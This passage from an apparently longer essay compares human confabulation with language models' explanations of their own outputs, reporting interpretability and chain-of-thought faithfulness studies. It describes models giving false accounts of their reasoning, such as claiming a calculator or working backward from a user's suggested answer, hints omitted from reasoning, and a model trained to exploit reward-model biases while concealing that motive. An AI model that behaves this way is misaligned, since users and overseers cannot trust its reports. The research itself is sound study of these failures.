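This result is less secure than it looks. People who had to give reasons corrected slightly more of the alterations (about 55 per cent, compared with 45), so the answers they accepted may have been ones they cared less about. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the effect, which could easily be due to chance. Including the corrected answers dilutes any real effect, because people who had corrected an answer no longer had a false position to defend. But if arguing for a position changes people's minds,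 we might also expect those who argued for longer to change more. Strandberg and colleagues timed the explanations in the second experiment and found no such relation among people who had accepted the altered answer.

The experiments also can't show whether commitment was responsible. Everybody stated the false position aloud to another person, which is a kind of commitment, but everybody also received false evidence about their own opinions. Bem's self-perception theory predicts that this evidence alone would change those opinions. Showing some people their altered answers in private, without asking them to say anything, would help separate the two explanations.

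Marking a scale is also a rather weak form of behaviour. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) extended this research to voting intentions, but people may not vote as they intend. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, published in *Psychological Science*, measured what people did. Researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and these people ate less egg salad, even four months later.

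Someone who has come to believe, through suggestion, that egg salad once made her ill might say, "I don't eat egg salad because it made me ill when I was six." This is false, because it never did. But "I don't eat it because I believe it made me ill" is true, because the suggested belief now affects what she eats.

### Can a false explanation be useful?

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argued in *Stranger than Fiction* (2018) that everyday confabulation has benefits as well as costs. Suppose a shopper chooses a pair of stockings partly because of its position, but says she chose it for its finer knit. Her explanation is ill-grounded and may lead her to other ill-grounded beliefs, for example about which brand to recommend. But she has no idea that the position affected her, so she can't give a better explanation or admit that she doesn't know. Giving a reason lets her keep seeing herself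 as a competent and largely coherent agent. Bortolotti thinks an accurate explanation, such as "I tend to take the one on the right", could not do this so easily.

Bortolotti considers some of these benefits epistemic, meaning that they help people gain knowledge. Someone who thinks of her choices as based on reasons is more likely to discuss them with others and learn from their replies. If the shopper says that she cares about the knit, a friend can correct her by pointing out that all four pairs are the same, but the friend would have nothing to correct if she just shrugged.

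This is a good argument for not treating every confabulation as a simple failure, but it doesn't make the explanations true. A patient who takes a sugar pill may feel better because he believes it is a painkiller. He is still wrong if he says the painkiller worked, and he may buy more of it. Confabulation carries a similar risk, because someone satisfied with a false explanation has no reason to look for the real one. If giving reasons does strengthen the effect Strandberg and colleagues found, it can also leave people more attached to an opinion they never held.

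People can sometimes get the benefits without the false claim. The shopper could say, "I don't know why I picked these, but I want stockings that last, and these look strong." She would be telling her friend what she values and committing herself to it, without claiming to know what caused her choice. Bortolotti could reply that hardly anyone thinks of saying this, because confabulation doesn't feel like guessing.

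### Ruth's coffee

Suppose Ruth sees two brands of coffee side by side in a shop. She takes the bag on the right, as she would have done whichever brand was there. When a friend asks why she chose it, Ruth notices the fair-trade label and says she wants farmers to get a decent price. She had not thought about farmers until then, but she means it, and she decides to buy fair-trade coffee in future.

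In April, the fair-trade coffee is on the right again and Ruth buys it. In May, the shop has moved it to the left and put a cheaper brand on the right. She looks for the fair-trade label, reaches past the cheaper bag and pays a pound more. In June, her brand loses its fair-trade status and she switches to another that has it.

"I bought it because it was fair trade" is false of Ruth's March purchase. If somebody had swapped the bags' positions, she would have bought the other brand, while moving the label from one bag to the other would have made no difference. In May and June, the label did make a difference. April is harder to judge, because the label and the position favoured the same bag. If Ruth looked for the label before she picked up the bag, and would have put the bag back without one, this was the first purchase that her reason explains. If she took the bag on the right without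 looking, her reason explained nothing until May. A sincere decision is therefore not enough, because the reason starts to explain her purchases only when it first guides one of them.

What she told her friend in March also helps explain what she did in May, because she might never have started to care about farmers if nobody had asked her. So a false explanation of one purchase helped cause a later purchase for which the same explanation is true.

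Even in May, though, if her friend was with her again, she may have paid the extra pound to avoid looking inconsistent, like the diner who ate his omelette because he had ordered it. Looking at what she buys when she is alone would help settle this.

By December, Ruth has bought fair-trade coffee every month since March. One short rule describes all these purchases, and making March an exception would only lengthen the description. By Dennett's criterion, the pattern is real and includes the March purchase. Ruth may even remember caring about farmers when she bought that first bag, just as the students in Bem and McConnell's experiment thought they had always held their new opinions. But she would have bought the other brand that day if it had been on the right.

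## Language models' explanations of their own outputs

Nobody could check Ruth's explanation against what went on in her head in March, but researchers can compare a language model's explanation with a recording of the calculation behind its answer. These recordings are very hard to read, so the comparisons are seldom complete. One of the clearest comparisons concerns simple arithmetic.

### How a model added 36 and 59

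In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They investigated how it got 95 when given 36 + 59.

The units of a network are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the first using 30 million "features", very few of which are active at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others between the question and the answer, and drew the result as a graph.

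The graph for this sum had two parallel routes. One dealt with rough size, and led from features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to a feature for a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digit, and led from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model had apparently memorised this last-digit result, as people memorise addition tables. Neither route gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

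The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, and it gives 95, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They also traced how the model reached the answer in the longer conversation, in case it had added differently there, and found the same features active.

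Both methods give the right answer, so they differ mainly in the mistakes they would produce. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 for this sum, but she can't make that mistake with 31 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. A system that combines a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit could be off by ten on either sum if the estimate was bad enough. Someone who believed its explanation would look for the model's errors in the wrong place.

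Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises from how the model was trained. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations of their own methods in its training text. It learned to add through many small adjustments to the network, and nothing in that process required its method to match the explanation. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people, too, often explain their own behaviour from a shared theory.

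The researchers had asked how the model got the answer, and its reply to that question was wrong. The reply could still be defended as a justification, because it shows, in steps that anyone can check, that 95 is correct. A person who simply remembered the answer might say the same if asked how she knew.

### How far to trust the tracing

The tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the questions they tried. They published cases that had worked, and say that even in those they found only a small fraction of what the network was doing. The method relies on a second network that imitates the first imperfectly. It also can't explain why the network draws on particular earlier words at each point, because it takes that part of the calculation as given.

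The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the original network. The features for adding 6 and 9 also became active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model gave the year as 1995, which is 1959 (the year before the first volume) plus 36. When the researchers replaced those features with the ones for adding 9 and 9, the year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the last-digit features play the role shown in the graph. It is harder to be sure that the model never carries a digit, because the graph leaves out so much that it could have omitted the carrying too.

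An explanation can also be right but incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One route inside the model runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But there is also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, as there might be in someone who had often seen the two names together. The explanation "Because Dallas is in Texas" therefore gives one real cause of the answer but omits another. The researchers found that several routes contributed to the answer for almost every question they examined.

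Davidson's problem was to distinguish the reason a person acted on from the other reasons she had. In a network, several causes usually contribute in different amounts, and an accurate explanation may have to mention more than one. For example, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. This reward model supposedly favoured recipes containing chocolate. The trained model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

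Lindsey and colleagues traced this answer mostly to what looks like a habit of mentioning chocolate in connection with cooking. Features that represented the reward model's biases contributed less, but when the researchers pushed those features strongly in the opposite direction, the answer changed to "vegetables". The explanations "I said it out of habit" and "I said it to please the reward model" would therefore both be partly true. The model was unlikely to offer the second, because Marks and colleagues had penalised it during training for mentioning the biases.

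### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An explanation written after a sum can't affect the result, but a model uses its chain of thought when it goes on to answer, so the written reasoning can be part of what produces the answer. A chain of thought resembles what people say while thinking aloud more than the reasons they give afterwards.

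A model's written reasoning can be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues used graphs of the model's internal computation to trace three pieces of reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it had no way of calculating directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and the graph suggested that it had guessed.

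In the third, it needed the same cosine as a step in a longer problem, and the user said they had worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from that answer. The cosine would later have to be multiplied by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning arrived at the new one. When they added similar suggestions to the square root problem, the model still gave the right answer.

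Researchers usually test written reasoning without tracing. They put something in the question that will push the model towards a certain answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and produced arguments for it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that their reasoning didn't mention the pattern in the examples.

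Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be a remark that the user thought the answer was C, or code that seemed to reveal the marking scheme. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, they checked its reasoning for any mention of having relied on the hint. They found one about 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

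These percentages are less reliable than they look. A model may change its answer when asked again even without a hint, so the hints did not cause all of the changes. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that such changes fall evenly on all the options. But if the hint gives the right answer, a model that tries again is especially likely to reach that answer without the hint's help. Another model usually judges whether the reasoning relies on the hint, and judges disagree. A newer judge found far more acknowledgement of the hints in DeepSeek R1's reasoning than an older judge found in the same text.

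*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning a model writes for itself with the answer it gives the user. It covers twelve models that anyone can download, and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4 per cent of these cases, in both its reasoning and its answer in about 32 per cent, only in its answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Models therefore mentioned the hint in their reasoning in nearly nine cases out of ten, but in their answers in only about one in three. The rates varied widely between models and between kinds of hint.

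A user who reads only the answers would therefore miss most of what the reasoning reveals. Several companies now show outsiders a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes it harder to know what the model wrote.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This view has some merit. The shopper who never mentioned the position of the stockings may still have compared their quality, as she said. Similarly, a model may work through a medical question in the steps it writes down, while a hint decides the outcome of one of them. Its reasoning would then describe the steps correctly but omit the hint's influence. One could test whether the written steps affect the answer by altering one and letting the model continue. But a patient who wants to know whether the advice would have been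 the same without the hint needs to be told about that influence.

### Predicting one's own answers

An unmentioned hint shows that a model's account left something out. To find out whether models know anything about themselves that others don't, researchers need to compare them with an outsider, like the observers in the psychology experiments. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a second model as the outsider. They count a model as introspecting if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model with the same training data would not report. This definition concerns access to information, not consciousness.

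Researchers asked models to predict features of replies they had not given, such as the second letter of the reply they would give if asked to continue a list of animals. Models were poor at this at first. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of question, Llama was right about its own replies 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, was right about Llama's replies 31.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4 per cent of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6 per cent of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly improved its predictions about Llama.

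In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a thousand replies from a different model, without showing it any predictions about its new behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour differed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself still matched the new behaviour more often (35.4 per cent) than the old (21.7 per cent).

The models were still wrong about half the time, and when the reply would be long, they did no better than always guessing the most common result. For instance, they couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model makes these predictions by working out its reply internally and then reading off its second letter. A man asked whether he would take the stairs can likewise imagine himself in the lobby and see what he does, but this doesn't tell him why he would do it.

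One experiment came closer to testing whether a model can explain why it gives an answer. The researchers trained Llama to predict whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. Llama was therefore no better than an outside model at predicting whether a certain influence would change its own behaviour, which is the ability that matters most for self-explanation.

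*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions this comparison. A model may predict itself better than another model can because the two were trained differently, without having any special access to itself. A fairer comparison would be with a nearly identical model. In the experiments, each model judged which of two sentences was more grammatical. Researchers can directly read the probability a model assigns to each sentence, so they checked whether its answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched a nearly identical model's. Across 21 models, they found no evidence of this. These models had not been trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't contradict that of Binder and colleagues, who also found little ability before training. But it makes it doubtful that models acquire this kind of self-knowledge simply by learning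 language.

### Macbeth buys a flat

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues tested whether models can report what drives their choices. Their method is similar to the one used in the research on how people choose homes, which was led by Adam Morris, who was also a member of this team.

The researchers invented a hundred characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth was buying a flat, for instance, and Thor a refrigerator. A computer picked random weights for five attributes of each product, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini learned these preferences from fifty examples of each character's choices, which never stated the weights. The researchers then used each model's choices on new examples to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, where the model could not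 see any of its choices, they asked it how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

If a model had guessed the weights from general knowledge, it should have guessed just as well before this training. The table shows the correlation between the weights a model reported and those that guided its choices.

| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The model before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
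| The model after it learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The model's reports clearly did not come from general knowledge. But a correlation of 0.54 means that they account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the real weights (0.54² is 0.29). After practice, in which the researchers showed the model the correct weights for half of the characters, its reports for the other half account for about 55 per cent. The final correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

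Practice also helped with characters whose preferences the researchers had not supplied, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This matters because researchers have not taught models most of what people would like them to explain. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's idea of what Valjean would eat comes from general knowledge, which could guide both its choices and its report. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to express preferences as numbers.

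Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to choose low ceilings may, as a side effect, train it to say that it cares about low ceilings, and they don't claim that the models introspected. Training would then cause both the choice and the report. The report would be accurate and useful for predicting choices, but it would not depend on whatever made the model choose. Testing this would require changing the preference inside the network without further training and seeing whether the report changed too.

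### Finding the altered sentence

In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity while the model was dealing with something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In control trials without an injection, the best models hardly ever reported one. Claude Opus 4.1, the most successful model, noticed and named an injected concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even at the most favourable strength. It sometimes did so before the concept had appeared in anything it wrote, so in those cases it can't have inferred the concept from its own words.

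Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the trick with the photographs. He put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. This suggests that the model's answer depended on its earlier activity, not only on whether the word suited the conversation. The experiment also shows that an explanation can be false even when it draws on real internal evidence, since Lindsey had planted the evidence here.

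Later research has made the results on injected concepts look less impressive. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports several difficulties that others have found. Ely Hahami and colleagues found that an injection can make a model more inclined to say yes to any question, including whether it has noticed something. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying what it is about. According to Shashwat Singh and colleagues, a model can pass some of these tests by using clues in the text or noticing that something is unusual.

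Rubin and colleagues avoided the model's tendency to answer yes by asking it which of nine sentences they had altered. They changed only the network's internal activity while it processed that sentence, not the words. Guessing would give the right answer 11.1 per cent of the time. They used OLMo 3, whose makers have published copies from many stages of its training. They also trained a probe, like the ones in the Othello study, to identify the altered sentence from the network's activity just before the model answered.

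| Stage of training and place of the change | Probe is right | Model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training, first layer | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Published model, first layer | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Published model, seventh layer | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the information was easy to read from the network, but the model's answers were no better than chance. The published model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, used the information well when the researchers made the change in the first layer, but much less well when they made it slightly deeper. A low score on one test therefore doesn't show that a model is generally unable to find the change.

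A high score doesn't show much either. Rubin and colleagues repeated the test, without asking any question, on untrained networks with random settings. After a very strong change, a probe still picked the right sentence 31.5 per cent of the time. A network of this design passes on traces of a disturbance whether or not it has been trained, so a model only has to learn to read those traces and need not understand the sentences.

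Training can also improve these reports. Hahami and colleagues trained small models to find the altered sentence more accurately. Zilu Tang and colleagues found that a model can accurately report an internal signal by relying on other information that correlates with it, and that training the model on deliberately altered signals reduces this reliance. To succeed in such training, a model would have to change its explanation when the cause changed, and could not just report what usually goes together.

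### The network and the character

When a model writes "I carried the 1", it is not obvious what "I" refers to. The network is a large set of numbers that can continue any text, including a recipe or a speech by Macbeth. People who use a chatbot mostly deal with one character, a helpful assistant. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. "I carried the 1" might then describe either the role or the network that plays it.

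In the experiment with the flats, Plunkett and colleagues measured how well the model's reports on each character matched the choices it made as that character. Suppose the model reports, as Macbeth, that it cares a great deal about high ceilings. This is accurate if the model favours high ceilings when it chooses for Macbeth. But the model would weigh features differently as another character, so "the model prefers high ceilings" is neither true nor false until the character is specified.

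A goal can also belong to the assistant without guiding everything the network writes. In the model with a hidden preference for whatever the reward model scored highly, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the reward model's biases. It was active in all of a hundred short exchanges formatted as conversations between a person and an assistant. When they gave the model the same questions without that format, the feature was active in only one, a request for a poem. The reward model supposedly gave higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. In one conversation, suppressing this and related features cut the chance that the assistant would start such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. If the assistant had explained that it added the verse to please the reward model, it would have been right about itself, but that explanation would have been wrong for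 most of what the network could write.

One might conclude that a chatbot's explanations are only ever about a character, and that nothing inside the network could make them false. Whatever the novel says about Dennett's character Gilbert is true of him, so if it says he adds by carrying, he does. On this view, the assistant's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is true in the story, and Lindsey and colleagues have discovered only how the network that writes the story works.

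But this makes the explanation true only by no longer answering the user's question. She wanted to know how her question had led to the answer 95, and only the network did any adding. An actor playing a mathematician isn't lying when he tells the audience how he solved an equation, because they know they are watching a play, but a user who plans to rely on the answer doesn't treat the conversation as a play.

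For many other questions, an explanation can be accurate without describing the network's workings. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has little money and asks which laptop to buy. It recommends one and writes that it chose this model because of her budget. The explanation implies that her budget made a difference, and she can test this without knowing which features were active in the network. If she asks again without mentioning money and the chatbot recommends a more expensive laptop, that supports the explanation. If the recommendation stays the same whatever she says about money, the explanation is probably false of both the character and the network.

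Such tests are much easier to run on a model than on a person. Sam could never repeat the evening of the party, but someone with a copy of the model can rerun a conversation with only one remark changed and compare the results, as often as she likes.

She should try several versions of each remark, because models are sensitive to wording. If either of two reasons would have been enough on its own, as Nora's might have been, she would still have to trace how the network computed the answer to find out which reason produced it.
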